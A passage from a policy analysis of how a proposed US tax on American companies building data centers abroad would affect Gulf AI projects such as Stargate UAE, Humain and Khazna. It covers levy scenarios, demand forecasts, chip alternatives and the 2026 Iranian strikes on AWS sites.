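| US company owns the data center | Microsoft's Saudi cloud region | Yes | Yes | Yes in Saudi Arabia; in the UAE only if BIS changes its list | Strong |
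| Gulf company owns it, US company operates or rents | Stargate UAE | Only if "build" includes operating or renting | Only if the ban covers leases and services | Same as above for a US chip buyer; G42 has until April | Strong on the US partner |
| Only the chips are American | A Humain hall for Saudi customers | No | Only if the ban covers chip sales | Yes | Mainly on the chip seller |
| No US participant | A site with Huawei chips and local customers | No | Very unlikely | Very limited | Diplomatic only |

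The second row matters most for the Gulf because it includes Stargate UAE and Microsoft's 200 MW expansion with Khazna. OpenAI will probably own neither the building nor the chips at Stargate UAE, so it would owe nothing under a narrow tax on what a company owns. Microsoft probably owns the servers in its Khazna halls, so it would owe money under any version that counts equipment.

A tax on builders has no effect on the projects in the third row, but a licensing decision can stop them entirely. A Gulf company that excludes American tenants to avoid Trump's tax would still depend on BIS to license its chips.

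Almost none of the big announced projects fall in the fourth row. Even there, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach US export rules, because it presumes that Huawei made them with American technology. Enforcing that against a Saudi ministry would be difficult and would erode some of the goodwill Washington has been building with Nvidia chips.

### A 10% levy on a 200 MW project

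Trump has proposed no rate. A 10% levy is only an illustration, but it makes the differences between the definitions easier to see.

Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE at $7.6 billion, or $38 million per megawatt, but doesn't separate the building from the chips. DataVolt's first 100 MW at Oxagon will cost $1 billion, almost certainly excluding chips, so $10 million per megawatt is a reasonable figure for the building, power and cooling. That leaves $28 million per megawatt for chips, servers and networking. For 200 MW, the building would cost $2 billion and this equipment $5.6 billion. The split combines two projects in different countries, so it could be quite inaccurate. TNW gives a total of $30 billion for the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which would reduce the equipment cost for 200 MW to $4 billion.

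If the landlord charges 12% of the building's cost each year, the rent would be $240 million a year. If it also supplies the chips and recovers their cost evenly over five years, with no interest or profit, that would add $1.12 billion a year.

| What the levy applies to | Taxable amount | 10% levy | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US owner's building | $2 billion | $200 million, once | US owner |
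| US owner's building and chips | $7.6 billion | $760 million, once | US owner |
| US tenant's rent, building only | $240 million a year | $24 million a year | US tenant |
| US tenant's rent, building and chips | $1.36 billion a year | $136 million a year | US tenant |
| Chips sent to the site | $5.6 billion | $560 million per delivery | Chip seller or importer |

A US company that owns the entire project would pay $200 million, less than 3% of the project's cost, if the levy covers only the building. The company could probably accept that cost to get a site running a few months earlier. If the levy also covers chips, the company would pay nearly four times as much, and would pay again on the chips each time it replaces them.

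Renting would reduce a company's levies only slightly unless the law excluded rent altogether. For 200 MW over five years, an owner would pay $760 million in levies, and a tenant renting both the building and the chips would pay $680 million. If the law excluded rent, a tenant like OpenAI would pay nothing.

If Microsoft rents the building from Khazna and brings its own servers, it would owe nothing under a levy on construction, but $560 million under a levy that included its equipment.

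The levy on exported chips would cost as much for a Humain data hall serving Saudi customers as for one owned by Amazon, because it doesn't depend on who owns the building. But it also has the worst legal prospects of the levies. The Export Clause forbids it on chips that leave from a US state, and an ordinary import duty collects nothing on chips shipped directly from Taiwan to the Gulf. The government would get its $560 million only by routing the chips through the United States first, as it does with chips for China.

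### If G42 becomes an American company

If G42 becomes an American company by April to keep its chip exemption, Stargate UAE could move from the second row of the project table to the first, because its builder would then be American. If G42 paid for the whole $190 billion Abu Dhabi campus, a 10% levy on it would be $19 billion.

Whether the tax would apply depends on how G42 makes the change. US tax law treats a company as domestic if it is organized under US law, whoever owns the shares. A Delaware parent would therefore make G42 American for tax purposes even if Abu Dhabi kept every share. If G42 instead sold 51% to American investors and left its parent in Abu Dhabi, it would still be a foreign company for tax purposes, although its large American shareholders might owe tax on their part of its income.

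According to Leber and colleagues, the UAE has reportedly agreed to make G42 a US company majority-owned by American investors. G42 would then meet almost any definition of an American company, so it would be fully exposed to a tax on US companies that build abroad.

G42 could try to split itself. The new US company that its executives were considering in September could own the chips and rent data halls from Khazna, which would stay Emirati under a different parent. A tax on construction would then not apply to the buildings, and the chips would belong to an American company, as BIS wants. But lenders would have to accept the new structure by April, and a levy on equipment would still apply to the chips.

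It would be odd for one part of the government to tax G42 for doing what another part had told it to do. But Trump said he had not discussed the tax with his officials, so he may not have considered G42.

### The case for a Gulf exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that US regulations already encourage American companies to build in the UAE. The July rule, published in the Federal Register, lets the approved US companies import thermal cameras and other controlled equipment "to enable data center buildouts in the UAE". Under the same rule, the UAE's access to chips should not compromise the buildout in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce similarly said it expected the Gulf's first big chip approvals, in November 2025, to "promote continued American AI dominance". Officials writing Trump's tax would have to explain why the same projects had become a threat within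 months.

The other argument is Gulf investment in the United States. The July rule values the UAE's direct investment there at over $1 trillion. That would be more than a sixth of all foreign direct investment in the country, so the figure probably includes pledges. According to TNW, the UAE says it is ahead of schedule on its promise to invest $1.4 trillion. Peng Xiao has also promised that G42 will match in the United States what it builds at home. His promise is more useful because it directly addresses Trump's complaint about lost data centers. An exemption could depend on it, for example by allowing G42 one megawatt in Abu Dhabi for each new megawatt that an auditor confirms it has built in Texas.

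Trump has also given countries better terms after they made deals with him. According to Lawfare, his metals duties are lower for British products that use British metal because of an agreement with the UK. The UAE already has an agreement on AI, and officials could use BIS's list of approved companies to write an exemption.

However, Trump spoke of "other countries" without exception and promised penalties for "companies that try and do it," as Mollman quotes him. Finland wasn't spared, even though its NATO membership is a firmer tie to Washington than the UAE's defense partnership, so friendship alone is unlikely to exempt a country.

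An exemption would also defeat much of the policy, because the Gulf is competing for the work Trump wants to keep at home. If the tax applied to Finland but not Abu Dhabi, Google could avoid it by moving training work to the Gulf, which would create no American jobs. Finland, Germany and Japan would ask for the same terms. Leber and colleagues already expected Israel and Saudi Arabia to seek what the UAE got in July.

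The agreements give the Gulf little legal protection. The United States has no comprehensive income tax treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and such treaties generally let it tax its own companies anyway. If the penalty came from Congress, the exemption would also need Democratic votes, and some Democrats already regard the UAE's chip privileges as a reward for investing in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business.

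An exemption for the Abu Dhabi campus still looks more likely than not if the administration writes the policy itself. Many of its agencies and favored companies have a stake in the project, which would be easy to exempt by name. Saudi Arabia has a weaker claim, since BIS gave it none of the UAE's terms in July. A company deciding on a site in Riyadh this winter should probably assume that any tax on American builders will apply there.

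## Could Gulf companies gain if US companies build less abroad?

Gulf companies would probably gain if US companies stopped owning data centers in the region but kept renting there, but they would lose if US companies stopped renting too. Gulf companies can borrow money and put up buildings on their own, but about half of the 11 GW that G42 and Humain plan is for mostly American tenants. They also need Nvidia's chips, which no supplier outside the United States can yet replace at gigawatt scale.

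### Money and skill

Khazna has the strongest record. In October 2025 it ran 25 data centers totaling more than 360 MW, according to S&P Global (2025), and it has since finished the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus. It holds 73% of the UAE market, Zawya reports. Its ten-year, $2.62 billion credit line comes from local banks, so it could keep building if American lenders lost interest.

That money would buy much more capacity in buildings than in chips. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* puts the cost of the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE at $8 billion to $10 billion. Per megawatt, this is close to DataVolt's cost at Oxagon, so it probably leaves out the chips. At that price, Khazna's credit line would pay for roughly 260 to 330 MW of buildings. Filling them with chips would cost another $7 billion to $9 billion, at about $28 million per megawatt.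 Khazna therefore does best with tenants that bring their own servers, as Microsoft probably does.

Khazna also needs big tenants. S&P Global notes that it offers only wholesale space, which means renting whole halls or buildings to a few large customers. If Microsoft gave up a plan to build its own data center, Khazna could offer it a building. But if Microsoft stopped selling cloud services in the UAE, a Dubai bank that used them would need new software as well as new space, and would have to get the software from a company such as Core42, G42's cloud business.

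Humain has much less to show. It planned to open sites of about 100 MW each in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to a table of Gulf projects from the events company Informa Connect. In September it announced that its first AMD chips were serving customers but did not say how many megawatts they used, so part of that 200 MW is probably late. The property consultancy Knight Frank expects Riyadh to add more than half a gigawatt before 2028, mostly because of Humain, according to w.media's *Middle East’s data center landscape poised for “dramatic” growth*. That increase is more than Saudi Arabia's total capacity in early 2026. Even if Humain's new fund raises its first $2.5 billion, that money, Aramco's cash and the Infra loans would pay for only about 150 MW of data centers, including chips.

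The Saudi company with the most data center capacity in operation is center3, part of the telecom group stc. Analysys Mason reports that it plans a multibillion-dollar expansion by 2030, including services for hyperscalers. It gets far less attention than Humain but has more experience running ordinary data centers, which would matter to a US cloud company looking to lease space in Riyadh.

Damac, a Dubai property developer, has plans as large as Humain's. Its chairman, Hussain Sajwani, who is close to Trump, has earmarked sites in 13 countries for a total of 6,000 MW, according to Al-Monitor's *'The Donald of Dubai'* (2026). Completing them all would cost about $66 billion, more than four times Sajwani's fortune. At $11 million per megawatt, that would again cover little besides the buildings. An earmarked site may never become a data center. But Trump's threat covered every foreign country,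 so Damac could offer a hyperscaler space in Europe or Asia as well as in Dubai. A Gulf company would then gain while most of the construction work went outside the Gulf.

Spending is still low compared with the plans. Analysys Mason expects investment in AI data centers in the six Gulf monarchies to reach $5 billion to $7 billion in 2026. At that rate, the $153 billion pipeline that MEED counts would take 22 to 31 years to build. Spending should rise as work on the large sites gets going, and MEED may be counting ordinary data centers too. Even so, Gulf companies would have to build much faster just to finish their own projects, let alone take over anyone else's.

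Running a large AI cluster also takes different skills from constructing its building. OpenAI and Oracle are due to run Stargate UAE, and Humain shares its AMD project with two American companies. G42 has some experience through Core42, which runs AI capacity in the United States, but only at tens of megawatts. Knight Frank concludes that growth in the region beyond the projects of Humain, Khazna and OpenAI will depend on partnerships with experienced international companies.

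### How much capacity depends on American tenants

Nearly all of the planned data center capacity in Abu Dhabi depends on US companies. The US and UAE governments set aside the 5 GW campus for US hyperscalers and cloud providers that they approve, and the only large project with a named user is the 1 GW for OpenAI.

Humain's position is less clear because it has named few customers. xAI accounts for 500 MW, Amazon for 50 MW and an unnamed US customer for another 50 MW. Together they would take nearly a third of the 1.9 GW that Humain wants by 2030. Google also has a $10 billion partnership with Humain, according to Latitude Media, but that doesn't show how much capacity Google will use. The American share could end up well above a third, or it could be lower if some of these customers never move in.

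### Local customers and exports

Customers that must store data locally are the safest market for a Gulf company. Saudi Arabia's personal data law restricts where companies can store some information, so a Riyadh hospital can't simply move its records to Frankfurt if its American cloud provider leaves. This market is growing but is small compared with the data centers planned in the Gulf.

If 360 MW is 73% of the UAE market, the whole market is roughly 490 MW, although Khazna's two figures may come from different dates. Saudi Arabia had 467 MW, which brings the total for the two countries to just under 1 GW, including space that American companies use. Khazna cites a forecast by the research firm Mordor Intelligence that capacity in the Middle East and North Africa will double in five years. If capacity in the UAE and Saudi Arabia doubled too, it would grow by about 1 GW, compared with the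 11 GW that G42 and Humain plan.

Growth could be much faster. Saudi capacity rose almost sevenfold between 2021 and early 2026, from 68 MW to 467 MW. Another sevenfold rise would be much harder from this larger base, but it would bring the kingdom to about 3.2 GW by 2031, enough to absorb Humain's 2030 target. Governments may help. The UAE announced in April that it wants AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of government sectors, services and operations within two years. But the country has only about 11 million people, and even heavy use by its government would probably fill only a small part of a 5 GW campus.

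The rest would have to come from abroad, and G42 has not announced any foreign buyers for the AI services that Peng Xiao wants to export. EconoTimes found no overseas customers or export revenue forecast in G42's announcement of the Abu Dhabi project. Xiao has said that the infrastructure could reach about four billion people through the UAE's network connections. That figure includes everyone within range of the cables, and most of them have no reason to buy anything from G42. OpenAI is the closest to a large export customer because it could serve users in India from Abu Dhabi, so G42 would lose much of its export plan if OpenAI left.

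### How much work could move from the United States

Jesse Marks, a fellow at AGSI, has published two analyses that seem to have opposite implications. The September analysis describes how constraints on building in the US are pushing Silicon Valley to look abroad. It adds that data centers will account for nearly half of the growth in US electricity demand through the end of the decade. The argument assumes that AI companies will build most of the more than 20 GW they have announced and that US constraints won't ease much.

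In *The Landlord Question*, by contrast, Marks doubts that enough of this demand will reach the Gulf. US AI developers have tied up most of their training compute through 2027 in long contracts with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so they have only marginal training runs to place elsewhere. Companies that need compute to run finished models for their own users are a larger market, but they care about price and delay, and Gulf data centers must compete for them with sites in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. Marks concludes that the Western customer base "may not be deep enough" to fill what the Gulf is building.

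Both analyses can be right, because they mostly concern different years. A contract that runs through 2027 is little evidence of what will happen in 2029, and the rest of Stargate UAE won't be ready before mid-2028. But developers have to find tenants for those buildings well before they open. Lawyers for those tenants will also ask whose law governs a model that a US company trains in Saudi Arabia. Marks says nobody has settled that question, which is part of the reason there are few training deals in the kingdom.

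Marks cites Brookings, a Washington think tank, as noting that constraints at home could push a meaningful share of future capacity abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) is more cautious. It treats this as an open question, gives no estimate of how much capacity might move, and describes its purpose as setting out questions for a nine-month research project. It also notes that the United States connects new sites to power faster than almost any other country, and that American developers are bypassing the grid by building power plants next to their data centers. Google's charity, Google.org, helped fund the project, and Google wants to remain free to build in Finland.

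CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* goes further than Brookings, calling Saudi Arabia and the UAE "increasingly indispensable" to the expansion of AI. That is too strong for two countries with about 1 GW of data centers between them, though their cheap energy makes them attractive.

The Gulf would need only a tiny share of the American buildout to gain. US developers have disclosed projects totaling more than 430 GW, according to a count by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in *建不建数据中心，美国一道难题* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That is roughly ten times the country's 2024 capacity, so developers will probably never build much of it. But if just 1% of the disclosed capacity moved to the Gulf, it would fill most of the Abu Dhabi campus.

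American politics could produce that 1%. Global Times reports that in September the House voted 417 to 3 to make AI data centers pay for all the power plants and lines that supply them. By early November the AP had called 34 races for governor, and 32 of the winners wanted tighter rules or limits on data centers, including 12 who wanted bans or pauses. Global Times has an interest in stories about American difficulties, but votes and election results are easy to check.

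Other countries would compete for any work that moved. *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests that US companies may turn to Latin America. Planned projects in emerging markets would nearly double the world's current data center capacity, according to S&P Global Ratings figures in Free Press Journal's *Emerging Market Data Centre Pipeline Doubles Current Global Capacity*, and India is one of the main contenders. A US tax on foreign data centers would not give any of these places an edge over the Gulf. But if US companies could still rent data centers abroad without paying the tax, countries with experienced local landlords, such as the UAE, would do best.

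### How long demand may last

A Gulf company that builds in place of an American one has to find tenants for fifteen or twenty years. Some analysts expect demand for data centers to level out in the coming years, according to *Will demand for data centres continue growing amid the AI boom?* (Bardsley, 2026), which The National published on the morning of 20 November, hours before Trump made his threat.

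Raymond Khoury of the consultancy Arthur D. Little said saturation could come around 2035, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). Khoury expects processors to become more efficient and specialized models to need less computing. Xavier Fresquet of Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi expects more computing to move to phones and other devices. Mark Daley of Western University in Canada sees no shortage of demand for now, because companies are racing to develop better models and struggle mainly to find grids that can support very large sites.

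Khoury's date depends on efficiency rising faster than use, but so far cheaper computing has mostly led people to use more of it. If he is right, a building that opened in 2028 would have seven years before the market stopped growing. At an annual rent of 12% of its cost, it would earn back 84% of that cost in that time, before interest and running expenses. Humain aims to reach 6 GW only in 2034, so some of its buildings would have about one year.

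Forecasts for the next few years are much more optimistic. The table uses figures from JLL, a property consultancy, as reported by EconoTimes; from EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026); and from Middle East AI News' *Middle East data centre growth to outstrip global markets*.

| Forecaster | Starting capacity worldwide | Forecast | Growth per year |
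|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | 103 GW | 200 GW by 2030 | 14% |
| Morgan Stanley | 136 GW at the end of 2026 | 316 GW in 2030 | About 23% |
| Knight Frank | About 60 GW | 93 GW at the end of 2027 | 24.6% |

The starting figures differ by more than a factor of two, so the forecasters can't be counting the same things. But even the slowest forecast leaves plenty of room for the Gulf. Stargate UAE and Humain's 2030 target total 2.9 GW, about 3% of the 97 GW that JLL expects the world to add. Cawley (2026), in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*, reports that customers are taking new space as soon as developers build it. That should help Khazna find users for any hall ready in the next year or two.

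But Middle East AI News also mentions a significant risk of oversupply. The consultancy Bain calculates that AI companies need to earn $6 trillion by 2031 to justify their data centers, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). If revenue fell short, companies would first give up their least convenient sites, such as a rented hall in Abu Dhabi that might attract a US penalty.

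### Chips, cloud services and models from elsewhere

Huawei is the only plausible non-American supplier of AI chips for a large Gulf site. According to a December 2025 report from the Middle East Institute, Huawei's Ascend 910C is one generation, or two to three years, behind the best American chips, and China can't yet make or deploy advanced chips at gigawatt scale overseas. The Institute wants Washington to bring the Gulf into an American technology bloc, so it has a reason to stress China's limits, but other evidence supports its point. Chinese AI companies are so short of compute that they rent American chips abroad, and Huawei is unlikely to ship hundreds of thousands of its best chips to Riyadh while Chinese customers are waiting for them.

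The lower efficiency of Huawei's chips would matter less in the Gulf than in most places because electricity there is cheap. Software is a bigger obstacle. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's CUDA software and would have to adapt them to run on Huawei's chips. A ministry that runs one Arabic model could do that once, but a data center company with fifty tenants would have to persuade each of them to do it.

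Small projects are more realistic. In 2025, Malaysia's national news agency reported that Malaysia was the first country outside China to use Huawei's Ascend servers and the Chinese model DeepSeek at a national level, though the Malaysian government soon distanced itself from the announcement. Huawei has had an AI data center in Riyadh since September 2023, so Saudi customers can already buy ordinary cloud services from a Chinese company.

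European cloud companies could replace some American tenants, but they would still need American chips. Nebius, the Amsterdam company interested in Oxagon, relies on Nvidia. No company in Europe, or in Asia outside China, sells nearly as many AI chips as Nvidia. South Korean companies make much of the memory used with these chips, and Taiwan manufactures the processors, but US export law covers many of the finished products.

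AI models are the easiest American product to replace, because a company can download an open model, run it on its own machines and keep using it whatever Washington decides. DeepSeek is open, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia have their own Arabic models. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, but that matters much less to a hospital summarizing its records than to a research laboratory. Open models still need chips, though. Knight Frank describes Humain as a way to reduce Saudi reliance on American software and infrastructure, but Humain buys its chips from Nvidia and AMD.

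Turning to Huawei would give the Gulf slower machines and, more seriously, put its supply of American chips and its American tenants at risk. G42 has said it won't do business with any company on the US export controls list, according to Transformer, and Humain has said it won't build on Chinese technology. If either broke that promise, Washington could hold up the company's next Nvidia shipment, and American tenants would probably stay away. Abu Dhabi would be risking several gigawatts of American chips to get perhaps tens of megawatts of Chinese ones. The threat of switching may still be useful in negotiations, but American officials can also see how much the Gulf would stand to lose.

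### If US companies rent but stop owning

Khazna would gain the most because it has finished buildings, access to local credit and a wholesale business that suits hyperscalers. Microsoft already rents from it. In Saudi Arabia, center3 and Humain would compete for tenants that no longer wanted to own a cloud region. Damac could look for similar tenants in the other countries where it has sites.

The gain would be modest, because Gulf companies already own the largest projects. Microsoft plans to invest more than $10 billion in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE by 2030, Global Times reported five days after the threat. At the $38 million per megawatt that Epoch AI gives for Stargate UAE, $10 billion would pay for about 260 MW, including roughly $2.6 billion of buildings. If Microsoft had planned to own all of those buildings but rented them instead, Gulf landlords would collect about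 $320 million a year, assuming annual rent of 12% of the buildings' cost. The true figure is probably lower, since Microsoft's plan may include halls it already rents from Khazna.

Landlords would also get some bargaining power. Marks notes that moving out is expensive once a tenant's data and customers depend on a building, so the owner can ask for better terms when the lease ends. Before signing, though, a hyperscaler can make Khazna compete with Damac, or Abu Dhabi with Mumbai.

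But if G42 becomes an American company by April, the tax could also apply to Khazna. The advantage would then pass to Humain, center3 and Damac, which would still be foreign.

### If US companies stop renting as well

Khazna would go from the biggest winner to the biggest loser. It would have 200 MW of finished buildings in Abu Dhabi without OpenAI as a tenant, and at a 12% rent it would lose about $240 million a year. If G42 has also paid for the chips, the lost income could reach $1.36 billion a year. While compute is scarce, G42 could probably find European or Indian users, but the two governments would have to admit them to the campus and the US Commerce Department would have to approve them. These users would know that G42 was in a hurry and would offer less.

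Humain would lose the 600 MW that xAI, Amazon and its unnamed American customer are supposed to take. DataVolt looks safer because Nebius is Dutch, but Nebius sells compute to American companies such as Microsoft, so it might need less space at Oxagon. Marks says Chinese companies would be the most natural replacements, but the November export rule requires a US license to rent them more than a small amount of advanced computing power.

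Some companies would still gain. Banks, hospitals and ministries that now use Microsoft or Amazon would need a local provider, and Core42, center3 and Humain could take on some of them. Huawei would compete for the same customers from its data center in Riyadh. But the whole local market is about 1 GW, and G42 would lose that much if it lost Stargate UAE alone.

Gulf investors in American data centers would do better than Gulf builders. MGX and its partners completed their purchase of Aligned in July and committed another $5 billion to the company, according to *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (Rahman, 2026). The Kuwait Investment Authority is one of the main backers of a $10 billion AI infrastructure company launched by the US investment firm KKR, according to Zawya's *KKR launches $10bln AI infrastructure company with Nvidia, Vistra*.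 Both funds would benefit if US companies needed more space at home. But Abu Dhabi would recover only a little of what it stood to lose, because its fund MGX shares ownership of Aligned with several other investors.

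## How do war risk and running costs change the Gulf's offer?

Cheap electricity probably doesn't make up for the risk of war in the Gulf, because electricity is less than a tenth of an AI data center's yearly cost once the chips are counted. Getting power sooner than in the United States might make up for it, but only if the data center then keeps running. Iranian attacks in 2026 disrupted Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain for more than six months, and a disruption that long would cancel much of any head start.

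### The attacks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. The zones are separate sites within 100 kilometers of each other, so one can take over if another has a fire or a power cut.

On 1 March, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, an AWS zone in the UAE caught fire. AWS said the cause was "objects that struck the data center", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the power, and AWS expected to reconnect the zone within several hours. A day later, AWS confirmed that drones had hit two UAE sites directly and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reported for the AP that the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water used to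 fight the fires ruined more equipment.

Bahrain was eventually hit harder. A second drone strike stopped work there again later in March, according to the Brazilian business site NeoFeed. Iran hit an Amazon facility in the country again on 1 April, a day after its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple by name (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). The next day, the IRGC said it had also struck an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government denied it, but Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a telecom company that works with AWS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*.

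A truce followed, but Trump declared it "over" in July. On 21 July the IRGC said that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central site in Bahrain. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*), and AWS's status page did not confirm it (w.media, 2026, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*). Satellite images did show damage to two data centers that month, so the missiles probably hit something.

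Iran's IRGC said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) suggests instead that the data centers were partly targets of opportunity, since Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones and a few of those that got through also hit airports and hotels. That may be true of the first day, but it doesn't explain well why Amazon was hit repeatedly in Bahrain.

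### What customers lost

AWS's estimate of the repair time grew from hours on 1 March to at least a day on 2 March, and it then warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). On 30 April it said repairs would take several months and that it had suspended billing for the UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

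*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in the zone that burned on 1 March. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. In a notice reproduced on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, AWS also listed the third UAE zone as affected, although it had been running normally in early March. AWS promised an update on restoring service "in the coming months".

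AWS said most customers had by then moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. It did not say how many had permanently lost data.

The first days were hard on ordinary people. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and call center went down, and the bank sent customers with urgent business to its branches, which did little to help workers who receive their wages and send money home by phone (IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*). Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank had milder disruptions. The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay reported outages, as did Careem, which runs ride-hailing and food delivery across the Gulf.

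These companies had mostly followed the usual advice to spread a service over two zones, but Iran hit two of the three UAE zones at once. In *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, an analysis for the research firm TeleGeography, Christian (2026) points out that customers were responsible for their own backups in other regions, and that some could not legally have them. Banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country. Those that did had to wait for service to return unless they broke the law by copying their data abroad.

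In Bahrain, customers who waited for a quick repair lost the chance to move their databases out. MongoDB, a US company that runs databases for customers on AWS, collected its regular notices about the incident in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). For the first three weeks it advised customers to consider moving. By 26 March they could no longer change their Bahrain databases, and by 1 April they could neither move them nor restore them from backups there. In September MongoDB marked the incident as "resolved" to tidy up its status page, but explained that it had not been fixed.

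### Hiding, hardening and spreading out

Operators have become more secretive since the attacks. Oracle, for example, is reluctant to publish the locations of its new Gulf sites. But a cloud operator's 20 MW hall in an industrial district is easier to keep secret than a campus of ten square miles. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of the construction site. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran had also attacked. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, also describes much bigger changes to the project.

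Four of Reuters' six unnamed sources said the 5 GW campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the UAE. Officials were considering building data halls underground and keeping the most sensitive data, such as the military's, at sites inside mountains in the north and northeast. The redesign also included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, more backup power and cooling, and probably blast-resistant concrete. The first phase was to go ahead at its original site, with some added protection.

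G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the details under review. The sources also said the first phase was continuing, so the two accounts don't really conflict. But Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan or what that plan would cost.

Spreading data centers out helps most against the kind of attack that hit AWS, provided the new sites are far enough apart. Zones within 100 kilometers of each other are far enough apart to protect against a fire, but they may be too close together in a war. Each site also needs its own grid connection, guards and air defense, and a very large training run has to be split across several sites, which is possible but slower and more complicated than using one campus.

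Protecting buildings from attack could also offset much of what the Gulf saves on power. At DataVolt's price at Oxagon, buildings for 100 MW cost about $1 billion. If hardening adds a fifth, they cost $1.2 billion, and a yearly rent of 12% of the building cost rises by $24 million.

### What continued

No large operator has publicly left the Gulf because of the war. AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment, and its chief executive, Matt Garman, said he was "as bullish as I ever have" been on investing in the region (Inside Telecom's *Trump Wants Big Tech to Build AI Infrastructure in GCC War Zones*). But Gulf governments are AWS customers, so he could hardly say otherwise. Oracle's decision to keep building new data centers after Iran claimed to have hit the company is better evidence of commitment. In March, Liang predicted that technology companies would probably find the exposure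 untenable (*Trump's Middle East AI data center push under threat from Iran conflict*). That looks too pessimistic so far, at least for ordinary cloud services.

The largest commitments are less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by mid-September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war would be a good reason to wait, but OpenAI was also cutting back its other foreign sites, so the delay can't be attributed to the war alone. G42 finished the first two buildings anyway, so it has taken on much of the risk that a signed lease would have shifted to OpenAI.

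Amazon may have delayed its repairs for a similar reason. Tom's Hardware noted in the spring that chips were in short supply and that starting repairs during an uneasy truce would be risky, which events in July confirmed.

### Insurance and loans

Ordinary commercial property insurance excludes war. Amazon's policies did too, according to *Drone Strikes Force AWS to Absorb $150M Loss, Insurance Excludes War Damages*, an item from the investor news feed Rallies. It puts the credits Amazon gave its customers at about $150 million. The item is weak evidence for the exact sum, which also leaves out the wrecked equipment. But Amazon could easily absorb a loss several times larger, since AWS takes in about $169 billion a year, or $150 million roughly every eight hours.

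Khazna and Humain don't have that cushion, because nearly everything they own is within range of Iran. They can buy separate war insurance, whose price depends on the site and how recently it came under fire. A 100 MW site and its chips would be worth $3.8 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE, so an illustrative premium of 1% a year would be $38 million. Lenders usually want their collateral insured, so a borrower that can't get affordable insurance needs a state to guarantee the loan.

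Much of the recent money in the Gulf comes from such lenders. Humain borrowed from a Saudi state fund in November, and Khazna's credit line is from local banks. Both companies might have borrowed from them in peacetime too, so this is weak evidence that foreign banks have pulled back. But this borrowing does mean that Gulf governments would lose money twice in a bad strike, as owners of the companies and as their lenders.

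### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a data center that stores one country's data in another country but under the first country's law. The host government signs an agreement not to enter the premises or seize the data, much as it would with a real embassy. Estonia, which borders Russia, made the best-known agreement of this kind with Luxembourg in 2017 so that it could keep copies of its population register and other essential records somewhere safer.

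Oracle is now offering digital embassies as it expands in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, Nagraj reports. They would solve the problem that trapped AWS's customers in March, at least for Gulf governments. The UAE could keep a live copy of a ministry's records in, say, Italy, under Emirati law. Banks and hospitals would probably need a rule change too, because an agreement about government records doesn't automatically cover a private bank's. Christian expects governments may have to amend their data laws to allow backups abroad.

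The idea also works in the other direction, with foreign governments renting space in the Gulf, but that is harder to sell after 2026. A promise of legal immunity doesn't protect a data center from drones, and a government that wants a safe copy of its tax records can choose less exposed places. An agreement between two other governments also doesn't stop US courts from ordering an American cloud company to hand over data it controls anywhere in the world. A cautious government might prefer to hold the encryption keys itself, or to have a local company such as Core42 run the machines.

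Neither version would fill a gigawatt campus built for hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A state's essential records need only storage and a modest number of ordinary servers.

### What electricity costs

A site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds $8.76 million to its annual power bill. Large buyers negotiate their own prices and rarely publish them, so the example below uses assumed prices of 5 cents in the Gulf, close to Saudi Arabia's long-standing industrial tariff, and 8 cents in the United States, roughly the recent average for American industry.

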